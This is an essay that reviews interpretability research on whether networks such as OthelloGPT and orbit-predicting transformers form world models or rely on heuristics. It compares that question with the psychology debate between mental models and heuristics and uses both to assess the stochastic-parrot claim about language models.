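| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. As a check, the researchers applied the same search to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples. They inferred that the transformer constructs a different law for each sample, as one might expect from a bag of heuristics.

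The poor predictions are good evidence that the fine-tuned network doesn't use Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it uses five different rules. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of predictions, and if no formula fits well, small differences between samples can change which one it returns.

In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received an orbit and ten true force values in a prompt, and most of their predictions were also poor. The prompt didn't label the values as forces, so the models had to infer this as well as calculate the remaining values.

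### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the orbit network before anyone measured it. They repeated the experiment, replacing fine-tuning with a linear probe trained on the network's frozen activations. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A formula fitted to the probe's output contained a $1/r^2$ term, although other terms remained.

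They attribute the damage to narrow data. The star's mass varied in the original training data but was always 1 in the solar-system data used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, neurons in the deeper layers carried less information about speed and distance but the same amount about mass. Narrow data doesn't explain the five formulas, because those came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied masses.

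Fine-tuning can also hide a failure. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. Linear probes for the total internal energy never reached a correlation above about 0.2, but full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, apparently by teaching the networks something they hadn't learned before.

The linear probe can't show that the network uses the force to predict orbits or would use it on a new task. Internò and colleagues compared its score with that of a linear probe on the raw coordinates, which reached 0.45. This baseline is easy to beat, because force isn't a linear function of position, and a network could make force easier for a linear probe to recover without representing gravity in particular.

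### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the original training instead. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, so it had to learn which tokens were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe explained only 86 per cent of the variance in the tokens' positions. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to past positions. The noise taught the network to recover from its own small errors.

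Those changes improved the predictions, but the network's internal variables depended on how much of the orbit it was given. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. The longer context also gave better predictions over many steps, which is a reason to expect ordinary training to favour ellipses.

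The force result is less surprising than the figure suggests. Over a short time step, acceleration is roughly the change from one displacement to the next, so the force on a planet of fixed mass is close to a linear function of the two positions the network receives and the third it has to output. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the force to see whether the orbit changed, or extract Newton's law as a formula. They also used a simpler dataset with one time step and the same central mass throughout.

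A network that predicts orbits by fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing the curve uses one compact method for every orbit it was trained on. It would fail a test for Newtonian force, but it would not be a bag of heuristics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from OthelloGPT's "mine" and "yours" variables that a model may not use the variables researchers expect. The inductive-bias probe compares a network with one model that researchers propose, so a low score is evidence against that model but does not rule out others.

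### Representations that a model doesn't use

A network can also represent the right structure and fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight language models a random walk over a hidden grid or line. Each place was named with an arbitrary word, so the models could learn the layout only from the prompt. As the walk went on, the models' vectors for neighbouring places became more similar, and distances between vectors increasingly matched distances on the grid.

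In the first experiment, the models had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when they continued the walk. When the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a reply first, they often failed, although their internal layout was as good or slightly better. A longer walk didn't help.

In the second experiment, the models saw up to ten examples of a rule, such as "go from each word to the word two cells below", and had to apply it to a new word. On four-by-four grids, they were right about 40 per cent of the time for moves of one or two cells. For moves of one cell, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right about a third of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models were right more than 75 per cent of the time, so failure to learn the rule explains only part of the problem. The models' internal representations of the same words reflected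 the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning they can be read but play no causal role in the response. They didn't edit the representations, so the evidence for this is indirect. The models may not have used the layout even to continue the walk, since they could do that by repeating a word that had followed the current one earlier. If so, the grid was a by-product of a local rule, and a researcher relying on a probe would have mistaken it for a world model.

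Commercial reasoning models did better. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models sometimes applied the rules correctly on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt gave the coordinates. All four models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a related gap in networks trained on a board game. A probe recovers a board position from the network, and the legal moves in that position match the true legal moves more closely than the moves the network accepts do. A successful probe can therefore make a network look more coherent than its behaviour is.

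### How probes and causal mappings find too much

Part of the problem is that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning. Garg proposes comparing it with two reference points. The floor, $\rho_O^2$, is the best score possible from a simple part of the input, and the ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, is the best possible from the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}$$

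where $R_H^2$ is the probe's score on the network's activations.

Garg tested this on transformers that estimate an average effect from several scientific studies. When he changed the data so that sampling error dominated, the probe's score for a quantity the network needs fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This need not mean that the representation got worse, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about 80 per cent of the gap. The same check strengthens the case for a world model in OthelloGPT, where the linear probe covers about 95 per cent of the gap between Garg's baseline without flips and a perfect score.

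Causal tests also need a limit on complexity. In a causal mapping, researchers match each variable of a proposed algorithm to part of a network, swap that part's value and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides if the mapping is simple, but with an arbitrarily complex mapping, a network can pass the test without implementing the algorithm.

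A network might look up 36 + 59 in a table and answer 95. Researchers who believe that it does column addition might try to set the carry to 0, which should change the answer to 85. A flexible mapping could read the pair 36 and 59 from the activations, replace it with a pair that has the same tens digits and the same last digit in its sum but no carry, such as 33 and 52, and write that pair back. The table then gives 85. The edit produces the answer that column addition predicts, although the network never computes a carry.

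The mapping did the arithmetic in this example. A flexible enough mapping can make any network that answers correctly and keeps its inputs distinguishable look like any algorithm for the task. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple mappings, such as fixed directions in the residual stream, and testing them on values that weren't used to choose the directions. But simple mappings can miss real structure, as the linear probes for black and white discs did.

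### A combined protocol

Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a state. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) discusses an imagined computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. A model that tracks each domino can predict which ones fall, but it misses the reason for the pattern, which is that 641 is prime. Researchers could add "641 is prime" as another state, but Gupta and Pruthi point out that such additions make it harder to falsify the claim that a system has a world model.

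A fair test of one network on one task would therefore begin with written predictions:

1. Define the states and transitions, and include at least one rival model, such as ellipses as well as forces, or groups of boards as well as single boards.
2. Write each account as a program that predicts the network's answers, including wrong ones. Choose inputs on which the programs disagree and that the network has the size and depth to handle.
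3. Probe for the states with a floor, a ceiling and an untrained network for comparison. Then edit them with one fixed method on cases that played no part in designing it.
4. Replace the relevant components with each program and measure how much performance survives. Compare programs of similar description length, counting exceptions.
5. Test new tasks with the network frozen and with it fine-tuned on varied data, and compare both with an untrained network.

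In OthelloGPT, for example, one test would compare the rule for A4 with what happens in row 2. The rule relies on D4 being occupied from the start, but D2 starts empty. A general procedure for flipping discs should work the same way in both rows, whereas a heuristic should appear mainly where it is often right. Comparing A4 with H5 would tell us less. Rotating the board 180 degrees swaps those squares and leaves the starting position unchanged, so the same heuristic is equally useful at both.

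The unified account fails if edits work only in cases like those used to design them, if components treat equivalent cases differently for reasons unrelated to the task, or if a list of separate rules predicts new errors better than the account's single procedure does. An error that the network's depth or input format makes unavoidable is not evidence against the account.

The bag-of-heuristics account is wrong if a short procedure, fitted to some cases, predicts the network's activations and errors in others, and if replacing the network's components with that procedure hurts performance no more than replacing them with separate rules. Finding neurons that respond to local patterns would not change this, since a network that runs an exact algorithm can have them too. If the short procedure and the separate rules predict the errors and the effects of edits and replacements equally well, and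 neither is clearly shorter, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either account.

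## Do people reason with mental models or with a toolbox of heuristics?

Psychologists have long had a similar dispute about people. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, made an early case for models. He argued that people predict events by translating external events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into events. This is how an engineer can predict whether a bridge will bear a train before it is built. Craik suggested that the nervous system carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of the person's possible actions, which lets the person try out alternatives before acting.

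Craik used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, even if the two look nothing alike. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers. It adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and the total closely follows the height of the tide. Craik expected every such model to break down somewhere, because it can't share all the properties of the original.

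He called the physiological evidence for his hypothesis scanty. According to *What are mental models?*, he also thought that reasoning relied on verbal rules. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later extended the idea of models to reasoning.

### Mental models and predictable mistakes

In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) assumes that each mental model represents what a set of possibilities has in common, and that its structure matches that of the situation as far as possible. He also assumes that models represent only what is true in a possibility, which reduces the load on working memory. In his theory, people build models from the premises and their own knowledge, then draw conclusions that hold in all of them. According to the rival theory, mental logic, people apply formal rules to the form of sentences, whatever the sentences are about.

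In one experiment, participants learned that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers. This doesn't follow, as the second of these two models shows:

| Person | First model | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | French gourmet who drinks wine | French gourmet |
| 2 | French gourmet who drinks wine | French gourmet |
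| 3 | French gourmet | French gourmet |
| 4 | – | Another gourmet, who drinks wine |
| 5 | – | Another gourmet, who drinks wine |

When the second premise was about Italians instead of wine-drinkers, very few participants concluded that some of the Frenchmen are Italians. Both problems have the same logical form, so formal rules alone can't explain the difference. Johnson-Laird proposes that people stop at the first model if it gives a believable conclusion, and look for a counterexample if it doesn't. But a simple heuristic of accepting believable conclusions would produce the same answers.

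A problem about playing cards is better evidence, because no answer to it is more believable than another. Only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

In one experiment, participants had to decide whether a hand of cards could contain an ace, given that only one of a set of statements about the hand was true. 95 per cent said it could. It can't, because an ace would make both of the first two statements true. People seem to picture the hands that make the first statement true, some of which contain an ace, and forget that the second statement would then have to be false.

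Johnson-Laird and his colleagues had been led to look for such mistakes by a computer program that represented only what is true. Participants answered 15 per cent of these problems correctly, compared with 91 per cent of control problems, where leaving out what is false doesn't lead to a wrong answer. These results strongly support models of some kind, but not necessarily Johnson-Laird's version. *Reasoning about possibilities* cites Koralus and Mascarenhas, who have their own model theory and explain a similar illusion differently.

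The theory also predicts that problems with more models are harder. Suppose that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, but not both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, but not both. Only two possibilities remain. If both statements allow "or both", there are five. Princeton students drew the right conclusion about 75 per cent of the time on the first kind of problem and less than 30 per cent of the time on the second. Members of the public did so just over 20 per cent and less than 5 per cent of the time.

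Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models leaves room for heuristics. He accepts that people use them to make decisions, and that quick intuitive reasoning builds one model without looking for others. Mental models also usually leave out what is false, a shortcut that works most of the time. But he argues that people can also search for counterexamples, which a set of shortcuts would not explain. When participants explained why they rejected conclusions that were possible but didn't follow from the premises, they gave a counterexample 51 per cent of the time.

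### The adaptive toolbox

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the economist Reinhard Selten and others studied how people make decisions with little time or information. They proposed that the mind has an adaptive toolbox of heuristics, each suited to certain tasks. A person typically picks one heuristic for a problem, whereas under the heuristics hypothesis for networks, many rules act together on one input.

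Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, build each heuristic from three parts. A search rule determines where to look for information, a stopping rule determines when to stop looking, and a decision rule determines how the person uses that information to choose.

Their best-known example is take-the-best, which chooses between two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It looks at one cue at a time, starting with the most valid. A cue's validity is

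$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of past comparisons in which the cue pointed to the right and the wrong city. Comparisons in which the cities don't differ on the cue don't count. The search stops at the first cue on which the two cities differ, and the person chooses the city that this cue favours. Take two imaginary cities:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B | Favours |
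| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No | Neither |
| Exhibition centre | 0.91 | Yes | No | A |
| Top football team | 0.87 | No | Yes | B |
| University | 0.71 | No | Yes | B |

Take-the-best stops at the exhibition-centre cue and chooses A. Tallying, another heuristic, counts the cues that favour each city and chooses B, by two to one. A third method could weight each cue by $2v-1$, which gives zero weight to a cue that is right half the time. It would also choose B, by 0.74 + 0.42 = 1.16 to 0.82.

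If the best weights for the four cues were 8, 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best would always agree with the weighted sum. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so the later cues could never reverse a choice made on an earlier one. Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment, as take-the-best does here.

### Why ignoring cues can help

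Todd and Gigerenzer report a contest on 20 real data sets, ranging in subject from house prices to the sleep of mammals. It compared take-the-best with tallying, Minimalist (a version of take-the-best that uses cues in random order), and multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the training data.

| Method | Cues used | Right on data it was fitted to | Right on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
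| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fits known data best but loses nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best loses four. Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

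Bias is how far the method's average prediction, over many possible training samples, is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Regression has low bias, but with few examples its weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Take-the-best estimates only how valid each cue is on its own and ignores how cues vary together, which increases its bias but reduces its variance. The formula doesn't apply exactly to choices between two options, but such choices involve the same trade-off.

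More data should therefore favour regression. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) confirmed this with one of the 20 data sets, which describes 22 houses by ten cues. After 20 training comparisons, take-the-best was better than regression at predicting which of two houses had sold for more, but after 100, regression was better. The original contest had also reduced measurements such as living space to "high" or "low", which removed detail that regression could have used. Simple heuristics can therefore compete with regression when data are scarce, but these results don't show that they are better in general.

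There is good evidence that people use one of these heuristics, the recognition heuristic, in which they choose a city they have heard of over one they haven't. More than 90 per cent of choices in Todd and Gigerenzer's experiments agreed with it. Agreement was still 92 per cent after participants learned facts suggesting that some of the cities they recognised were small.

The evidence for take-the-best is weaker. When participants had to look up cues, some compared the options on one cue at a time, as the heuristic requires, especially under time pressure. Many others seemed to use more complex strategies or didn't fit any clear category.

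### Who chooses the tool?

Todd and Gigerenzer admit that they haven't explained how people select a heuristic from the toolbox. The gap matters because they reject theories in which people calculate whether looking for more information is worthwhile, since this calculation can be harder than the decision itself. If people had to calculate which heuristic is best, they would face the same difficulty. Feeney (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, warns that the theory can lead to an endless series of decisions about how to decide.

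*Heuristics all the way up?* (2000) suggests that people could use similar heuristics to choose which heuristic to apply. Todd and Gigerenzer reply, as summarised by Stearns and Dreher (2016) in *Todd and Gigerenzer precis of simple heuristics that make us smart*, that the choice doesn't have to be optimal and that the task and the available knowledge already rule out most heuristics. A person may still have several left to choose from.

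Payne and colleagues had proposed in 1993 that people balance a strategy's accuracy against its effort, so that time pressure pushes them towards simpler strategies. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies*, explain how people could do this without calculating the best strategy. Each strategy $i$ has an expectancy $q_i$, which increases by the reward it earns whenever the person uses it. The probability of choosing it is

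$$p_i = \frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}$$

If two strategies both start with a value of 10 and take-the-best earns a reward of 5, the probability of choosing it rises from 50 to 60 per cent. In Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, people who received feedback gradually came to use whichever strategy worked better in their environment. Learning from reward ends the regress because it requires no further decision about how to decide.

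The learning model still assumes that people already have the strategies and can tell which problems belong together. In a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's article, Baguley and Robertson argue that selecting and applying a heuristic seems to require a more or less elaborate representation of the domain. *Smart people that make simple heuristics work* (2000) similarly argues that the core of ecological rationality is choosing heuristics and learning which cues matter. If these critics are right, using the toolbox requires the kind of knowledge mental models contain, at least for unfamiliar problems.

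### Simulating falling blocks

Intuitive physics, people's everyday understanding of how objects move, looks like a natural place to find Craik's small-scale models. *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people run something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person would imagine several slightly different versions of it, because vision is imprecise, and run each one forward. If the tower fell in seven of ten runs, the person would judge that it had about a 70 per cent chance of falling.

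A computer model of this process closely matched people's average judgements about whether towers would fall and in which direction, and did so better than exact physics. Some towers are stable but so delicately balanced that people expect them to fall. Small errors in judging where the blocks are would produce this mistake.

In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found that participants often judged a combination of two physical events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Someone who estimates probabilities by counting simulated runs shouldn't make this mistake, because every run in which a tower falls and hits a wall is also a run in which it falls. Using a separate set of runs for each question could reverse the order by chance, but it would not produce a consistent bias.

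Johnson-Laird reports the same fallacy in explanations. More than 500 Italian high-school graduates judged why a gun might not have fired. They ranked "someone emptied the gun and there were no bullets in its chamber" as more probable than either half alone. People may therefore judge physical events partly by how well the events fit together as a story, whether or not they also simulate them.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015) argue in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about the physical world. They argue that it can't account for how people reason about scenes they know little about. For example, anyone can tell that a ball in a closed box will stay there when someone carries the box upstairs, without knowing the ball's size or the route. They add that people make large, systematic errors that an accurate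 simulation would avoid.

Johnson-Laird's models avoid the first objection because one model can represent what many possible boxes and routes have in common. But such a model wouldn't explain why one tower looks slightly less stable than another, which simulation explains well. The two kinds of model differ enough that evidence against a physics engine in the head is not evidence against mental models in general.

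### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues argue that heuristics and regression are two ends of one scale. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner combines the data with a prior, which represents the reasoner's earlier expectations. Their first model assumes that the direction of each cue is known, for instance that having a university makes a city more likely to be the larger of two. Each cue's weight has a prior that favours values near zero, and a parameter $\eta$ sets how far from zero the weights may plausibly lie.

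When $\eta$ is very large, the prior hardly matters and the model behaves like regression with known cue directions. As $\eta$ approaches zero, all the weights shrink. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which option wins, so only their relative sizes matter. Parpart and colleagues prove that for every cue

$$E\!\left[\frac{|w_i|}{\eta}\right] \to \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

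All cues therefore end up with equal weight, whatever the data say, and the model becomes tallying.

A second model, whose prior suppresses only information about how cues vary together, can reproduce take-the-best. In the limit where that information is fully suppressed, each cue's weight is proportional to $2v-1$, where $v$ is the cue's validity. If the model follows only the strongest cue, it makes the same choices as take-the-best. If it instead counts the cues on each side, it becomes a version of tallying that learns the cues' directions from the data.

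On all 20 data sets from the original contest, priors of intermediate strength did best. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics do well because they act like strong priors that roughly suit the environment. But the best strength varied between data sets, so a person would need some way to find it.

Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, argue that probability theory is the best tool when people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, but not otherwise. A defender of the toolbox could say that choosing a prior is a problem where people don't know all of these. Parpart and colleagues claim that more information always helps. This holds for a correctly specified Bayesian model, but people may not have one.

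The derivations show that there is no sharp boundary between the choices these heuristics make and those regression makes, but the mental processes may still differ. Take-the-best can stop after one cue, whereas the Bayesian model uses all of them. The step from many cues to one also comes from the decision rule the researchers chose, not from the prior. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics as approximations that require less computation, or uses an intermediate method that heuristics happen to resemble.

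Their scale is also limited to ways of weighting cues to choose between two options. It doesn't include Johnson-Laird's models or simulated towers, so it can't show that a heuristic and a mental model are the same thing.

*The ABC of heuristics* (2026) comes closer to doing this by connecting heuristics with Bayesian inference. It uses approximate Bayesian computation, in which a reasoner generates imaginary data from each hypothesis and compares a few simple summaries of them with those of the real data. Participants saw the components of a device activate in various orders and judged which ones activated others. A model that compared simple counts matched their judgements at least as well as standard Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did. People who reason this way would need a model of the device to generate the imaginary data and a heuristic to compare them with what they saw.

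## What the findings mean for the claim that language models are stochastic parrots

People rely on heuristics and still understand much of what they say, so finding heuristics in a language model doesn't show that it understands nothing. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case that language models lack understanding in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the risks of training ever larger models on text from the internet. They call a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely those forms are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning".

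The phrase became a slogan, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an online post, blames much of the later confusion on the lack of a clear definition. The original paper makes several separate claims, and research on the inside of networks can test some of them better than others:

| Claim | What research on a network's internals can show |
| --- | --- |
| Models combine word forms they have seen, by probability | Whether the probabilities come from stored sequences, word counts or more general rules |
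| No model of the world lies behind their text | Whether a network represents the states of a task and uses them |
| They have no access to meaning | Little, until people agree on what meaning is |
| Readers supply the coherence | Very little, because this is a claim about how people read |

No experiment could refute the "by probability" part of the claim, because every language model outputs a probability for each token. This includes OthelloGPT, which computes its probabilities from an internal representation of the board.

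Bender, Gebru and colleagues base their claim about readers on conversation, in which speakers share common ground and keep track of each other's beliefs and intentions. They argue that people do the same with any text in a language they know, so readers find intentions in it even if nobody had any. They worry that readers will therefore trust text that no one is accountable for. That risk exists whatever goes on inside the model. But when a program can check the output, such as whether a move is legal or a sum is correct, its coherence can't come only from readers.

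### More than stored sequences

The crudest form of the parrot claim, that a model stores sequences or counts which words follow which, doesn't fit the networks researchers have examined. Beckmann and Queloz describe this view as treating language models like enormous n-gram models, which count, for instance, how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a". But OthelloGPT still made legal moves when its training data lacked a quarter of all possible games. And the Llama neuron for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 covers 4,216 subtractions of numbers up to 300, so it groups them by the size of the answer rather than by their wording.

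Induction heads are further evidence against the crude version. These are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Jordan" followed "Michael" once, they raise the score of "Jordan" when "Michael" appears again. An earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to a token marked with the current token. This also works on random tokens, which can form sequences that never occurred in training.

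Heuristics are much less of a problem for a subtler version of the claim. Critics of language models had already used them as evidence. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) cites a study that tested whether BERT, an early transformer, could tell if one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on the words the two sentences shared, although "the dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "the cat chased the dog". On examples designed to make such shortcuts fail, it did worse than chance.

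The subtler version of the claim is that models learn rules about patterns in text that work in familiar cases and may fail elsewhere. The taxi network trained on shortest routes behaved this way when a single detour caused most of its rides to fail, and Mitchell expects the same brittleness in language models. But failures alone can't establish this version either, since TaxiGPT makes illegal moves even though its map is nearly complete. This version is also less plausible where the rules fit together into one general method, as they seem to when Llama adds small numbers.

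### Structure and reference

Critics can accept all of this and reply that internal structure, however orderly, is not reference to the world. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to convey. To understand an expression $e$ is to work out the intent $i$ behind it. A model trained only on text sees many members of $E$ but none of $I$. They argue that it therefore can't learn how the two are related, however well it learns the patterns in $E$.

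They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", but it couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer.

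Beckmann and Queloz retell a thought experiment by Li, first author on the original OthelloGPT study. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text can't be grounded in a model of the world, because training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. OthelloGPT's training didn't include that either, or even a board, yet the network formed a model of the board and uses it to choose moves. The 2021 argument therefore has a gap, because training on sequences alone can produce a model of the process that generated them.

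Whether that model refers to anything is a separate question. Yuan and Søgaard describe a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, meaning one that preserves structure. In Othello, updating the map after a move should give the same result as making the move and then mapping the new board. But different things can have the same structure. If a war game had the same rules, with towns changing sides instead of discs changing colour, OthelloGPT's activations would fit it equally well. Li and colleagues put "world" in quotation marks and stipulate that in Othello it consists of the board position.

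The objection can't rest only on the lack of contact with physical objects, though, because Bender and Koller allow that intents can be about abstract things, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. OthelloGPT's training games were also abstract, since a program generated them without any physical discs. But the games lacked intent, because nobody means anything by a random move. OthelloGPT therefore doesn't refute the claim that text alone can't teach a model what people mean, but its success does weaken the general assumption that a network can't learn about anything missing from its data.

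Computer programs come closer to a fair test because their meaning is exact. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and imagine a model trained on code without any inputs or outputs. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a related experiment by Charles Jin of MIT, who trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot. The model first produced random instructions, then correct syntax. About three quarters of the way through training, it began to write correct programs for more than 90 per cent of prompts.

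A probe could read the robot's state from the model's activations. To check that the probe wasn't computing the state itself, Jin changed the meanings of the instructions. The probe did not adapt to the new meanings, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot's state under the original ones. But Jin's training data included the programs' inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to do this from code alone.

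Bender and Koller's argument from form also applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. Developers now train many models on images as well, and tune chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures of the bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. This doesn't show that Claude grasps what a speaker intends, but an argument about systems that see only text can't rule out that possibility.

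### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from a different idea of understanding, which they take from Wittgenstein: seeing connections. They distinguish three tiers.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. It can be static, as when an MLP layer responds to the Golden Gate Bridge by adding that it is in San Francisco, or dynamic, as when OthelloGPT updates its board after a move. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them all. The main example is the small network that replaced its memorised sums with an algorithm based on angles.

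These tiers are more useful than a yes-or-no question because each one can be tested on a particular subject. But the main examples come from three different networks, and none shows a language model reaching all three tiers on one subject. The best evidence for the highest tier comes from a network that does only modular addition. Someone who defines understanding as recovering a speaker's intent could accept all these findings and still say the networks don't understand language.

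Beckmann and Queloz add that language models usually run several different mechanisms in parallel. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path in Claude 3.5 responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general. Another responds to the name, raises the score of "basketball" and suppresses the alternatives. They also cite researchers who found a general procedure, a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can override it. Believable conclusions also misled Johnson-Laird's human participants.

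Mitchell treats such sprawling collections of rules as evidence against the idea that models understand. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people look for a few simple principles because they can't keep a thousand heuristics in mind, whereas a network can store that many. This is a good reply if the only objection is that the rules are inelegant, but it is weaker if the rules fail on new cases, where a short general rule usually works better.

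The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a position between the two sides, telling Communications of the ACM that language models have "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", which help them decide what to say. These modest world models work alongside shallower heuristics. The same article describes how a model can get an intermediate step right and still give a wrong answer. When asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model readily identifies Stevie Wonder in an early step, but if that result reaches the later layers too slowly, the model fails to find his mother. Mor Geva, whose group at Tel Aviv University ran the study, found that larger models also tend to use the first half of their layers for a single fact.

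### Would a world model be enough?

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a good world model would fall short of human understanding. One of their examples is Don Zagier's proof that every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares.

The proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers with $x^2 + 4yz = p$. For $p = 13$ there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A cleverly chosen rule pairs up the triples and always leaves exactly one over, so their number is odd. Swapping $y$ and $z$ also pairs them up, and since their number is odd, at least one must be left over. A triple is left over only if $y = z$, which gives

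$$p = x^2 + 4y^2 = x^2 + (2y)^2$$

For 13, the triple is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 9 + 4.

Anyone can check these steps, but many mathematicians who have say they don't understand the proof, because they can't see why someone would think of these triples or of the first pairing rule. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model could likewise follow each step without capturing why the steps come in that order. They make a similar point about Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A model could simulate electrons jumping between fixed orbits but miss the reason Bohr proposed them, which was to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

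They argue that treating such reasons as further states of the model would make the theory circular, because the states would already contain the understanding the theory is supposed to explain. They claim only that a world model is the wrong test for understanding, not that AI systems can't understand.

Gupta and Pruthi's standard for understanding is much higher than the one in the parrot dispute. A mathematician who can check Zagier's proof but doesn't see the point of it would fall short of their standard without being a parrot. A network can therefore do far more than stitch together word forms and still lack the kind of understanding they describe.

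### The strongest current systems

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Bender said that getting plausible text out of a chatbot tests only how closely it models its training data. She asked for extraordinary evidence that models understand, based on data that companies don't hide. Bubeck called the matter "both parrot and spark". He agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, and thinks people can judge understanding only by questioning a system in depth.

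Two behavioural results from 2026 are hard to explain by word associations, but they also show limits. GPT-5.4 could search the star graphs of Xu, Jettkant and Ruis without writing out its reasoning, but only up to seven steps. GPT-5 could sometimes use the lines that Lepori and colleagues described in a prompt, but it did much worse with grids. Companies have since released stronger models, so these limits may not apply to the best systems now.

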